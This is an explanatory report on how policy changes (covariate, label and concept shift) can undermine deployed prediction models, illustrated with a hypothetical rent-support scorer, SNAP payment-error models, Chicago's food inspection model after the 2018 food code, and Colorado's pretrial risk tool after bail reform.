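# Evaluating a deployed AI system after a policy change, when new data is scarce

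## What can a rule change do to an AI system already in use?

Public agencies use AI systems to rank restaurants for inspection, flag benefit applications for further review and advise judges on whom to release before trial. Most of these systems are statistical models trained on past cases. Some newer ones are language models, which read documents or answer questions from the public. A system is deployed once its output starts to affect real cases.

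A rule change is a change in the law, regulation or agency practice under which a deployed system works. The system learned from cases that staff decided under the old rules, so it can be wrong about new cases after the change. It can also keep accurately predicting something that no longer matters to the agency. The agency would like to know within weeks whether either has happened, but the outcomes needed to tell often take months or years to arrive.

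### A model that scores benefit applications

A hypothetical county gets 1,000 applications for rent support a month. Some payments are wrong because, for example, a clerk mistypes a wage or an applicant forgets to mention a job. Experienced staff have time to recheck about 200 applications before payment, so the county buys a model to choose them.

The model uses facts about each application, such as household size, rent and type of income. Statisticians call these facts features and write them X. The developers fitted the model to past applications that auditors had examined in full, each with a label, Y, recording whether the payment was right or wrong. For a new application, whose outcome is still unknown, the model produces a score, here an estimated probability that the payment is wrong. Staff recheck every application that scores above the county's threshold of 30% and pay the others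 without rechecking them.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the model gives only two scores: 40% to applicants with irregular income and 10% to those with a steady wage. A full audit of one month's applications, before any corrections, would find this:

| | Payment wrong | Payment right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income, score 40% (staff recheck) | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Steady wage, score 10% (no recheck) | 80 | 720 | 800 |
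| All | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 16%. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. It is perfect here, because the observed rates in the rows, 80 of 200 (40%) and 80 of 800 (10%), match the predictions. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. In the columns, half of the 160 wrong payments have the higher score (the model's sensitivity), and 86% of the 840 right payments have the lower one (its specificity). A common summary of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn wrong payment scores higher than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The county's model has a mediocre AUC of 0.68 despite its perfect calibration.

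Real models work the same way. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) adapts a public model that ranks households for review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The model's features include household size, income, housing costs and the time since staff last approved the household. Its label is whether the payment was off by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal 2024. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a much cruder score, used in a risk profile for student grants. The score multiplied a factor for the type of education by the sum of two others, based on the student's age and distance from the parents' home. A score of 80 or more put the student in the top risk category.

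### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A rule change reaches a model through its cases. Write P(X) for the mix of cases, P(Y) for the base rate, P(Y|X) for the chance of the outcome among cases with given features, and P(X|Y) for what cases with a given outcome look like. The rows of the county's table show P(Y|X) and the columns show P(X|Y). Researchers have named three patterns of change in these quantities, in a literature that *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces to work by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues in 2009 and Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012:

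- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The mix of cases is new, but cases with the same features have the same chance of the outcome as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. The outcome is more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look as they did.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. Cases with the same features now have a different chance of the outcome, or the outcome has a new definition.

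The county could face each of them. It might raise its income limit, so that people with irregular income make up half of all applicants. It might drop the penalty for reporting a pay rise late, after which wrong payments double even though the mix of applicants stays the same. Or it might simplify the form for irregular income and introduce a complicated overtime rule for wage earners. The model and its two scores stay the same in all three cases.

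| | Before | Covariate shift (income limit) | Label shift (penalty) | Concept shift (forms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady / irregular applicants | 800 / 200 | 500 / 500 | 743 / 257 | 800 / 200 |
| Wrong payments among those scored 10% | 10% | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| Wrong payments among those scored 40% | 40% | 40% | 62% | 15% |
| Base rate | 16% | 25% | 32% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% | 50% | 11% |
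| AUC | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The scores are still correct after the new income limit. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only P(X) changes, provided the new cases fall within the range of the old ones, though its discrimination may rise or fall. The county's problem is that 500 applications now score above the threshold and staff can recheck only 200. A real model, however, may make larger errors on the kind of case that has become common. Its overall error can then be much worse than the old test suggested, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) notes.

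Label shift has the opposite effect. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC hold, as van Amsterdam also proves, so staff still recheck cases in a sensible order, but every score is now too low. An agency that learns the new base rate can correct for it, but the correction may leave many cases unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes tests on a classifier that can decline to answer. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, its precision under the old settings fell to 0.753. Correcting exactly for the new base rate brought precision back to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of cases.

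Concept shift is the dangerous kind of change because software that watches only the features would not detect it. The county's model now ranks applications worse than a coin toss would, but the mix of incoming applications is still 800 steady and 200 irregular. When the distribution of features, P(X), has not changed, comparing old and new features gives no information for correcting for the shift, according to *Available Guardrails*. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) describe a more general limit in *Entropic Projection Alignment*: if the old and new conditions are incompatible, no reweighting of old data can give a reliable estimate of the model's error.

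The base rate rose in all three cases, so a jump in wrong payments is very weak evidence about whether the county can still use its model.

The direction of causation can help us guess which shift to expect. Van Amsterdam separates features that help cause an outcome, as age does for a future heart attack, from features that the outcome causes, such as the signs a stroke leaves on a brain scan. Irregular income is a cause of errors, so a change in who applies would plausibly leave P(Y|X) unchanged. A payslip that contradicts the declared wage is a symptom of an error already made, and an increase in such errors would look more like label shift. The evidence for this rule of thumb is suggestive at best. Across 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models, the variance in AUC from place to place was about eight times as large for models that forecast as for models that diagnose, but only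 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data had nothing usable on calibration.

### What a rule change can alter

Rules usually change several at a time. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025) describes how a single US law changed much of SNAP on 4 July 2025.

The rule change altered who is in the system. Veterans, homeless people and young adults who had aged out of foster care lost their exceptions from a work-related time limit, and the eligibility of non-citizens changed too. As people leave the caseload, P(X) changes. This would be pure covariate shift only if the remaining households had the same chance of a payment error as before, which is doubtful because caseworkers could make mistakes applying the new set of exceptions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns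 that remedies designed for covariate shift alone, or for concept shift alone, cannot handle a combination of the two.

The law also changed what counts as a correct payment. Some households used to qualify automatically for a standard utility allowance because they received energy assistance. Now only those with an elderly or disabled member do, and the others must have heating or cooling costs. So if two new applicants with identical features applied on 3 July and 5 July, the same payment could be right for the first and wrong for the second, which is concept shift by definition. Smaller redefinitions happen every year. For example, the largest error that SNAP auditors ignore rose from $57 to $58 for fiscal 2026, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025), so a $58 mistake counted one year and not the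 next. Chicago's 2018 food code was a much larger redefinition.

Concept shift takes its plainest form in language-model assistants, where X is the public's question and Y is the correct answer. The law changed the correct answer to "Does being a veteran exempt me from the time limit?", but the wording of the question is the same.

How strictly staff record an outcome matters as much as how it is defined. Suppose the county's auditors used to catch 60% of wrong payments and, after a new instruction, catch 90%. Recorded error rates rise by half in every group, so a group at 10% goes to 15% and a group at 40% goes to 60%, though applicants and clerks make no more mistakes. The system's predicted probabilities no longer match the recorded rates, but it still ranks the groups correctly. If the instruction covers only self-employed applicants, the ranking may be wrong too.

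People also respond to rules. Dropping a penalty produced label shift in the county's table because the extra mistakes came from the same kinds of applicant in the same proportions. If they had all come from wage earners, it would have been concept shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes changes in behaviour that come from outside from those caused by acting on the model's own output. It gives the example of hospital readmission, where a high-risk score prompts preventive care and the patient stays well, so the relation between features and outcome changes from the one in the old data. A rule about what staff must do after a high score can therefore cause concept shift by itself. If the county starts phoning high scorers to go through their paperwork, wrong payments among them may drop from 40% to 15%, and the model will look badly miscalibrated because the calls prevented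 errors it had predicted.

Finally, the agency's goals may change. P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all stay the same when this happens, and no statistic computed from scores and labels will show the change.

### Accuracy, results and goals

Agencies tend not to distinguish between three questions about a deployed model. Is it still accurate? Do decisions made with it still turn out well? Does it serve the policy goal, meaning the public result the agency now wants?

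Accuracy measures how well a model's scores match the labels, but judging whether decisions turn out well requires comparing what happened to people with what would have happened to them without the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in cancer care. A hospital wants to reduce radiotherapy near the end of life, so it keeps the treatment for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have benefited go without and die sooner. Because the model predicted these early deaths, its discrimination stays the same or improves. The paper also shows that when staff treat high-risk patients and the treatment helps, the AUC can fall because those patients did well.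 The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past in which doctors treated everybody or nobody. They establish that a model can cause harm while its accuracy remains good, and the paper's simulations show the same result with treatment effects of ordinary size, but neither establishes how often this happens in practice.

A model can also remain accurate without serving the programme's goal. Say the county council decides that the programme's first duty is to make sure no tenant gets less than the law allows. Of the 80 wrong payments among applicants with irregular income, 72 were too high and 8 too low. Among wage earners, 30 were too high and 50 too low. The council's decision doesn't change the model's calibration or its AUC of 0.68. But rechecking the model's 200 top-scoring applications finds 8 underpaid tenants, while rechecking 200 drawn at random would find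 about 12, so random selection would serve the new goal better.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case in the United States, where a scheme scored people claiming unemployment benefits by how long they would probably stay on them and sent the high scorers to compulsory employment services. Black and colleagues had studied the scheme in 2003, with a model that predicted better than those of other states, but the predicted duration turned out to be generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency could still defend the model if it wanted to reach the worst-off first, but not if it wanted each place on a course to do the most good. More accurate predictions would not have made the model suitable for that second aim.

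SNAP's new law creates a milder mismatch between what the model predicts and how states are judged. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefit bill if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. That rate is the total dollars overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits. The model that Chohlas-Wood adapts predicts only whether a household has an error above the tolerance, so a $60 error counts the same as a $600 one. Chohlas-Wood also warns that payment accuracy is only one measure of how well SNAP serves households, since extra reviews can delay approvals and burden people with requests for documents.

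### Why new outcomes are scarce

Some outcomes take years to observe. A model that predicts heart attacks over ten years can't be fully checked for ten years. Other outcomes are rare. If one application in 200 involves a forged lease, the county sees about five a month, and eight in one month is weak evidence of a change.

A subtler cause is selective labels, which are outcomes that an agency sees only for the cases it chose to inspect, release or approve. Liu and colleagues point out that a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether that person would have. The county likewise rechecks only applications above its threshold. After the concept shift in the table, its staff would find 30 wrong payments a month among applicants with irregular income, down from 80, and could easily conclude that the new forms were a success. Meanwhile, wrong payments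 among wage earners, whom nobody rechecks, would have risen from 80 to 240. Ulichney and Coston note that hidden labels can also cause the opposite error, making P(Y|X) appear to have changed when it has not.

SNAP avoids that problem because state auditors examine a random sample of households every month. A state can look at its own audits fairly soon, but the official error rates take much longer. The rates for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, came out on 24 June 2026, as Richardson (2026) reported in *USDA*.

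Grace periods lengthen the wait, because states may leave errors that result from a change in federal law out of their error rate for the first 120 days. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Questions and Answers on Quality Control (QC) Variance Exclusion* (2025) sets this window at 4 July to 1 November 2025 for the new work rules and utility allowances. The window covers the entire part of fiscal 2025 when the law was in force, so the first official rates to include errors under those provisions will be for fiscal 2026. On the same timetable, they will appear in June 2027, almost two years after the rules changed. Researchers outside government have even less to work with, since the newest public file of individual SNAP cases in November 2026 still covered fiscal 2024.

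## What happened when Chicago changed its food code?

In 2015 Chicago began using a statistical model to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The model predicts violations of the food code that the city replaced in July 2018. The city had published the model and its training data, which let two teams of outside researchers examine both closely. But both used records from before the new code, and no public record shows how well the model ranked restaurants afterwards.

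### The model and its test

Chicago has over 15,000 food businesses and about three dozen inspectors, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. The Chicago Department of Public Health's *Understand Health Code Requirements for Food Establishments* lists two routine inspections a year for the riskiest businesses, one a year for the middle group and one every other year for the least risky. A state review in 2012 found that the city was not meeting inspection requirements, according to PBS's *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media*. A model could reorder visits so that the same inspectors reached dangerous kitchens sooner.

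*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes how the city's model works. Until July 2018 the food code listed 45 possible violations: 14 critical ones that posed an immediate health hazard, 15 serious and 16 minor. The model was trained to predict whether an inspector would cite at least one critical violation. The developers fitted it to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, of which 14.1% had a critical violation.

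The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of 16 features by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆x₁₆

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a critical violation. Raising a feature by one multiplies the odds by e to the power of that feature's weight. Ten features describe the business and its surroundings, including its licences, the time since its last inspection, the day's temperature and the number of burglaries nearby. Two of those ten record whether the last inspection found a critical or a serious violation. The other six features show which of six groups the inspector belongs to. For a restaurant that would otherwise score 10%, some of the weights work out like this:

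| Feature | Weight | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector from the strictest group | +1.555 | 34% |
| Inspector from the most lenient group | −1.306 | 3% |
| Critical violation at last inspection | +0.427 | 15% |
| Licence to serve alcohol | +0.411 | 14% |
| Serious violation at last inspection | +0.302 | 13% |

*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) prints the weights for past critical and past serious violations the other way round. With either set of weights, a restaurant's own record counts for much less than who its inspector is.

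The developers tested the model on inspections from September and October 2014. Inspectors visited 1,637 businesses in their usual order and cited 258 of them (16%) for critical violations. The developers then sorted the same visits by the model's score and calculated when each would have happened if inspectors had started at the top of the list and made the same number of visits each day. Inspectors had found 141 of the 258 offenders (55%) in the first half of the period. The first half of the sorted list contained 178 (69%), and inspectors would have reached offenders an average of 7.4 days earlier.

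This was a simulation, and no inspector followed the ranking. The calculation assumes that an inspector who cited a restaurant on 20 October would also have cited it on 3 September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, because violations of the food temperature and food storage rules were more common in summer. The results also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and inspectors would have visited some offenders later than they really did. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* points out that inspectors would not have found more violations in total, only the same ones sooner.

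### Strict inspectors, lenient inspectors

The city's analysts had sorted inspectors into six groups by how often they cited critical violations, and named the groups after train lines to protect identities. Singh and colleagues found that the purple group cited a critical violation in 41% of its inspections and the brown group in 2.5%.

To check whether purple inspectors had dirtier kitchens on their rounds, Singh and colleagues compared consecutive visits to the same restaurants by inspectors from different groups. Purple inspectors often cited a critical violation where a brown inspector had found none on the previous visit, and the reverse was much rarer. The same pattern held across all six groups. The visits took place at different times and the inspectors' assignments were not random, but it is hard to see how changes in the kitchens could explain a sixteenfold gap.

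The label therefore measured inspectors' habits as well as kitchen hazards. A low citation rate doesn't prove that an inspector misses hazards, since some inspectors prefer to help the owner fix a problem on the spot. But a restaurant could rank high because of who inspected it. In the city's test, according to Kannan and colleagues, all 99 restaurants whose last inspector was purple ranked in the top 234. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99, so the model predicted citations well. Those citations don't show whether the 43 kitchens were more dangerous than others that brown inspectors had passed.

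Purple inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city, so the ranking favoured those areas. Singh and colleagues simulated the ranking over 16 periods of 60 days. Under the inspectors' actual order, critical violations took about equally long to find in all nine regions. Under the model's order, they took longer than average to find in five regions, including two where the delay was at least 10 days longer than average. The team found only small differences by race and income, but was unsure whether its method could measure them properly.

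Some of the model's advantage may not have been achievable. The simulation changed when visits happened but kept the same inspector for each, so the purple inspectors would have had to rush through their visits first while the brown ones waited. Singh and colleagues tried six remedies. Retraining the model without the inspector features narrowed the gaps between inspector groups but brought no clear improvement across regions, probably because other features were correlated with the inspector groups. Ranking each group's restaurants separately worked better, making waiting times much more equal across regions, but it lost some of the improvement in speed.

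### After the launch

The health department was using the model by 30 July 2015, according to *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, 2015). To find out whether the model helped, Kannan and colleagues compared hit rates (the share of inspections that found a given violation) before and after January 2015. Their data covered 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints, from January 2010 to June 2018.

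The team reasoned that if routine inspections were catching problems earlier, inspectors answering complaints should find no more violations than before, and perhaps fewer. But hit rates rose in both kinds of inspection. The team suggested that restaurants opening and closing had changed the mix of restaurants, or that better training had made inspectors stricter. Department staff attributed the rise to changes in the inspection programme after feedback from the state.

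So the model's benefit was unclear even before the food code changed. But the comparison could easily miss a real benefit. A gain of seven days on visits that are six months or more apart would barely affect how many violations customers notice first, so even a model that worked as promised might not visibly change these figures. The January start date makes the comparison less informative still if inspectors were not yet using the ranking by then.

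Hit rates are also a doubtful measure of food safety, the policy's goal. A high rate can mean that inspectors are finding hazards or that inspections are failing to prevent them. Kannan and colleagues compare routine inspections with FINDER, a system that flagged restaurants using Google users' locations and their searches for symptoms. From November 2016 to March 2017, FINDER had a hit rate of 52.3%, compared with 22.7% for routine inspections. But it prompted inspections of only 132 businesses, while inspectors made 9,495 routine visits, and it could flag a restaurant only after people had started to feel ill.

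There was also a gap in the labels. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Follow-Up Report on CDPH Food Establishment Inspection Audit* repeats the office's 2016 finding that the department had not made all its required routine visits. In 2015, it made the required number to only 43.9% of high-risk businesses and 80.1% of medium-risk ones. For low-risk businesses, the figure was 24.8% over 2014 and 2015 together, so about three-quarters of them had no routine inspection in two years. These figures cast doubt on Kannan and colleagues' view that there was little risk of the model distorting its own future training data, because inspectors visit every business and the model only changes the order. If a low score can mean no visit rather than a late one, the city has a problem of selective labels.

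### What the new code changed

The Chicago Department of Public Health's *Chicago Food Code Major Changes* lists what was different from 1 July 2018. Some changes altered the label, some altered the two features built from past violations, and most altered both:

| Change | What it alters | How |
|---|---|---|
| "Critical" becomes "priority", "serious" becomes "priority foundation", "minor" becomes "core" | Neither, in itself | Software that searches for the old words finds nothing |
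| 45 possible violations become 63 | Both | The list has new items, and old items split or move |
| Inspectors mark most items as in or out of compliance | Probably both | Inspectors may record violations more consistently |
| Minimum for hot food falls from 140°F to 135°F; maximum for cold food rises from 40°F to 41°F | Both | Soup held at 137°F is no longer a violation |
| Businesses need a written employee health policy | Features only | A missing policy is a priority foundation violation, the successor to "serious" |
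| Businesses need hand sinks in or next to all bathrooms, dishwashing areas and food preparation areas, including bars | Features, and the label if a missing sink is a priority violation | More businesses fall short |
| Equipment from before July 2018 is exempt from new requirements if it works well and does not harm food safety | Features, and the label where the requirement is a priority item | Two identical sinks can get different verdicts |
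| Inspectors issue no citation for breaking a new requirement at the first inspection | Both | Some violations are missing from the first round of citations |

The new temperatures are the clearest case of concept shift. Food temperature was the most common critical violation under the old code, and inspectors cited it in 9.3% of routine inspections. A restaurant that kept its soup at 137°F throughout the summer of 2018 broke the old rule but complied with the new one, and none of the model's 16 features would have changed the day the new code took effect.

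The model gives businesses with licences more than four years old a slightly lower score (a weight of −0.164). The exemption for old equipment would help these businesses most, so that weight may have become too close to zero. The hand sink rule covers bars, so it might have made an alcohol licence a stronger sign of violations. Nobody has published figures that would confirm either guess.

The change also renumbered the checklist items. In the old code, items 1 to 14 were the critical ones, and item 3 was food temperature. On the new checklist, item 3 covers what managers and staff know about reporting illness, and temperature has separate items for cooking, reheating, cooling, hot holding and cold holding. A program that still treated items 1 to 14 as critical would produce wrong labels without any error message.

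An inspection of a sandwich shop on 30 July 2018 shows how this can happen. The inspector found no written health policy and recorded this under item 3 as a priority foundation violation, with no citation. *JIMMY JOHN'S Gets Conditional Pass on Health Inspection*, a page on the independent website Chicago Restaurant Inspections, labels the same violation critical. The record also raises a second problem, because software would treat this as a past serious violation at the shop's next inspection if it counted recorded violations, but not if it counted citations.

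The past-violation features also took longer than the label to reflect the new code. At a restaurant's first inspection after July 2018, the label was based on the new code, but the features still described an inspection under the old one. Both reflected the new code only from the second inspection. For a business due one visit every other year, the second inspection could be as late as 2022, even if inspectors kept to schedule.

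Nobody could have predicted the overall effect on the base rate. Looser temperature limits would reduce violations, new requirements would add some, and the first-inspection rule would keep some of the added violations from being cited until inspectors returned. Citations might have fallen and then risen even if restaurants had not changed how they cooked.

The model's reliance on inspectors may have protected its accuracy when the food code changed. If the city's software had stopped recognising past violations and set both features to zero, a restaurant that used to have both would lose 0.729 from its sum, which halves its odds and lowers a score of 19% to 10%. By comparison, the odds for a restaurant with a purple inspector are 17 times those for an otherwise identical restaurant with a brown inspector. As long as strict inspectors stayed strict, the ranking could have kept predicting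 citations fairly well, but it would also have kept the unfairness that Singh and colleagues describe.

Kannan and colleagues hoped, however, that marking each item in or out of compliance would make inspectors more consistent. If it did, the model's largest weights became too large, and restaurants with purple inspectors stayed near the top of the ranking for a reason that no longer held. The city also expected to add 20 inspectors to its existing 38, CBS News reported after the Inspector General's follow-up. New inspectors have no citation record to use in assigning them to a group.

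### Why a year of results was not enough

When Kannan and colleagues published their analysis in 2019, the city had about one year of inspections under the new code. They considered retraining the model on that year alone but thought it might provide too little data. Some businesses are due an inspection only every one or two years, so many would be missing, and the rest might not be representative of Chicago's restaurants. Many would also have only one inspection under the new code, while the model needs two, one for the past-violation features and another for the label.

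They advised matching the old violation codes to the new ones in a table called a crosswalk, so that the city could keep training the model on its older inspections. They also advised keeping the most recent year out of the training data and using it to check the model's predictions.

This advice is sensible, but during the year it sets aside for checking, inspectors were not issuing citations for new requirements on their first visit to a business. If they kept to their 2015 pace, fewer than half of the high-risk businesses had a second visit within the year, and medium-risk businesses were due only one visit. Most of that year's labels would therefore come from visits where inspectors did not cite violations of the new requirements. A model could predict those labels well and then do badly once inspectors began to enforce the whole code. The city would have done better to check the model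 separately on first and second inspections, though this would have left it with far fewer results for second inspections, which mattered most.

Further updates to the rules also took effect on 1 February 2019, seven months into that first year, according to the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Food Code Rules Update*. The department later proposed adding severity levels that were missing from some of its rules. Until a rule has a severity level, nobody can be certain whether a violation of it should count toward the label.

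### Did the city retrain or replace the model?

No public record shows that Chicago retrained, replaced or withdrew the model after July 2018. Kannan and colleagues wrote about it in 2019 as a system still in use. The city's public copy of the code on GitHub was last updated on 15 April 2019. In January 2026, the city's project page still described only the original model and its 2014 test.

None of this proves that the city kept running the old model. The public code is a near copy of the department's version, so staff could have updated or stopped using their own version without changing the public one. But a restaurant owner or resident cannot tell which of these happened.

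Much of the evidence needed to test the old model now exists. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspections* dataset, which includes a note about the July 2018 change, runs from January 2010 to the present, so it contains more than seven years of results under the new code. An outside researcher could score those inspections with the published weights and check whether the businesses ranked highest still had the most violations. However, the researcher would have to leave out the inspector groups, which had the largest weights in the model, because the city does not include inspector data on its public portal.

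## Did bail reform make risk scores wrong?

Chicago's new food code changed what inspectors counted as a violation, whereas a bail reform can change how people behave, including the behaviour that a model predicts.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Under money bail, defendants who can't pay a deposit usually stay in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. Reformers have promoted these scores as a replacement for money bail, so courts have often started using them at about the time bail rules changed.

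### Zombie predictions

Koepke and Robinson argued in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that models trained on data from before a bail reform keep predicting risks that the reform has reduced. They call these "zombie predictions". Developers train a model on people released in earlier years, when courts did little to help them come back, and the model learns which kinds of defendant tended to miss court. After the reform, the court starts sending reminders or assigns each defendant a pretrial officer who keeps in touch, so some people who would have forgotten their hearing now turn up. But the model has no feature for reminders or pretrial officers, so it gives the same defendant the same score as before.

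Suppose that 40 of every 100 defendants with a certain score used to miss court, 25 because they forgot and 15 for other reasons. If reminders get 20 of those 25 to come to court, the rate falls to 20%, but the judge still sees a score based on the old 40% rate. This is concept shift, and selective labels can hide it because if the judge jails these defendants based on the score, nobody finds out that most of them would have come to court.

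The economist Robert Lucas made the argument more generally in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists fitted equations to past data and used them to forecast the effects of new government policies. Lucas objected that the equations described how people had behaved under the old policies, and that people would adapt to new ones. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But workers who expect higher prices ask for higher wages, and high inflation then no longer comes with low unemployment.

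In the notation used for the county's model, the developers estimated P(Y | X, old rules) and the court needs P(Y | X, new rules). Old data can supply the second only if we know which parts of people's behaviour the rules leave alone. Lucas wanted economists to model the aims and constraints behind people's choices. A court could do something similar by recording why people miss hearings, since a reminder helps someone who forgot and does nothing about someone who fled. (Lucas was mostly concerned with people who anticipate what the government will do. A reminder works even on a defendant who has never heard of the reform.)

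The logic seems sound, but we can't infer from it how large the error is, or even that every reform makes scores too high.

### What happened in Denver

Colorado seems to offer a direct test. In 2012 the Pretrial Justice Institute, the JFA Institute and ten counties finished the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT). It adds up points for twelve items, such as having another case pending (13 points) or having no phone (5 points). The total, from 0 to 82, puts the defendant in one of four risk levels. In May 2013 the governor signed a law that discouraged money bail and directed courts to use the least restrictive conditions that would work.

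The Colorado Criminal Defense Institute's *The Colorado Bail Book* (2015), a manual for defence lawyers, includes early results from Denver. They can be set against the rates that the developers had projected:

| Risk level (points) | Missed court, projected | Missed court, Denver 2014 | Denver rate as a share of projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–17) | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 2 (18–37) | 15% | 14% | 93% |
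| 3 (38–50) | 23% | 16% | 70% |
| 4 (51–82) | 49% | 23% | 47% |

Each risk level still had a higher rate of missed court dates than the level below it. The scores remained calibrated at the low end but not at the high end, where defendants missed court less than half as often as projected. A judge who relied on the projection would have expected about half of level 4 defendants to miss court, when more than three in four were appearing.

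Zombie predictions would produce this pattern if the reform helped the people with the highest scores most, but several other things would produce it too.

### Reform or place?

The projection came from ten counties, but the results came only from Denver. Denver may always have had lower missed-court rates than the other counties, and the published figures don't include its rates from before the law, so we can't tell from them whether they fell. Denver's mix of risk levels already differed from the projected mix in 2012, before the law. A different mix doesn't by itself change the rate within a level, but level 4 covers a wide range of scores. If Denver's level 4 defendants mostly scored in the fifties and those in other counties scored in the sixties, Denver would have had a lower rate at that level even without the reform.

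The way Denver counted may also have made its results look better than they were. The figures are preliminary and cover only closed cases of defendants supervised by pretrial services. If a defendant misses court and disappears, the case stays open, perhaps for years, so the count leaves out some of the worst failures. More of these missing cases would be at level 4 than at level 1. Judges also chose whom to release, and if they kept the most worrying level 4 defendants in jail, those they released would have done better than level 4 defendants as a whole.

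Another possibility is that the projection was too extreme from the start. The developers chose their twelve items from 177 variables, using records of about 2,000 people. A search that wide picks up some chance patterns that disappear in new data. As a result, high-risk groups should turn out less risky than projected, and low-risk groups riskier. Denver's low-risk groups did not turn out riskier, so this can't be the whole explanation unless Denver's rates were lower in general.

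It is also unclear how much the law had changed by 2014. Luna (2017) points out that the law still let courts impose money bail on low-risk defendants, and that judges who were used to the old system did so. This led to lawsuits, including one against Denver's county court. According to the Colorado Criminal Defense Institute, some courts elsewhere in the state still started from a fixed schedule of bail amounts, and others used the CPAT sparingly.

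This uneven take-up would at least allow a better comparison. A researcher could calculate Denver's missed-court rates for 2011–12 and 2014, at the same scores and counted the same way, and do the same for a county that had barely changed its practice. If Denver's level 4 rate was already near 23% before the law, the gap comes from differences between places. If it fell from 45% to 23% while the other county's fell from 45% to 38%, the reform might account for 15 of the 22 points. This assumes that the two counties would otherwise have moved together, which the researcher could check against several earlier years. A reform that starts everywhere in a state at once, as New Jersey's did in 2017, leaves no such county for comparison.

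### Colorado's later results

A larger study makes the Denver figures look stranger. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) covers 3,386 CPAT cases from 2015 and 2016 in seven counties, 45% of them from Denver. In that study, 30% of defendants missed court at least once.

The new sample's overall rate of missed court, 30%, is higher than the 23% for Denver's riskiest level in 2014. Even if Denver defendants in the new sample had missed court at that 23% rate, the other six counties would have needed to average 36% for the overall rate to reach 30%. That is possible, but a difference in counting seems more likely.

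The study also gives the share of defendants at each level (11%, 37%, 29% and 23%), which allows a rough test of calibration. With that mix, the original projection implies that 24% would miss court, and Denver's 2014 rates imply 16%. Whether the original projection was too low or too high depends on what counts as missing court. In fact 30% of defendants missed court, so by that measure the projection was too low, the opposite of a zombie prediction. But Terranova and Ward also report that only 20% missed court in a way that led to a formal sanction such as a warrant, and by that measure the projection was too high.

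Changes in court practice can affect which cases meet that definition, even if its wording stays the same. In a later sample of 3,757 released defendants, whom officers assessed between November 2018 and February 2019, 23% missed court and 7% missed court and were formally sanctioned for it. Since 2015–16, the share who missed court had fallen by about a quarter, and the share sanctioned for it had fallen by almost two-thirds. Defendants may have behaved better, but judges may also have become slower to issue warrants, or the records may have improved.

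The ranking had problems too. With the 2015–16 mix of levels, the projected rates imply an AUC of about 0.71, and Denver's 2014 rates imply about 0.60. Terranova and Ward measured an AUC of 0.54 for missed court dates, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. If that is right, updating the rate for each level would not have been enough, because the levels no longer separated people well. This problem isn't visible in the Denver table, which shows only that the rates were in the right order.

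Some of the weakness had nothing to do with the reform. Staff in different counties scored items differently. One pretrial officer told the researchers that when a defendant with several drink-driving convictions denied having an alcohol problem, colleagues would record one anyway, although the instructions were to rely on the defendant's answer. The CPAT also had no item for whether the defendant had missed court before. Terranova and Ward built a replacement that included one, and it reached an AUC of 0.65 in the pilot. But among the defendants on whom they tested their recommended version, the missed-court rates at its four risk levels were 9%, 29%, 33% and 34%, so the top three levels hardly differ.

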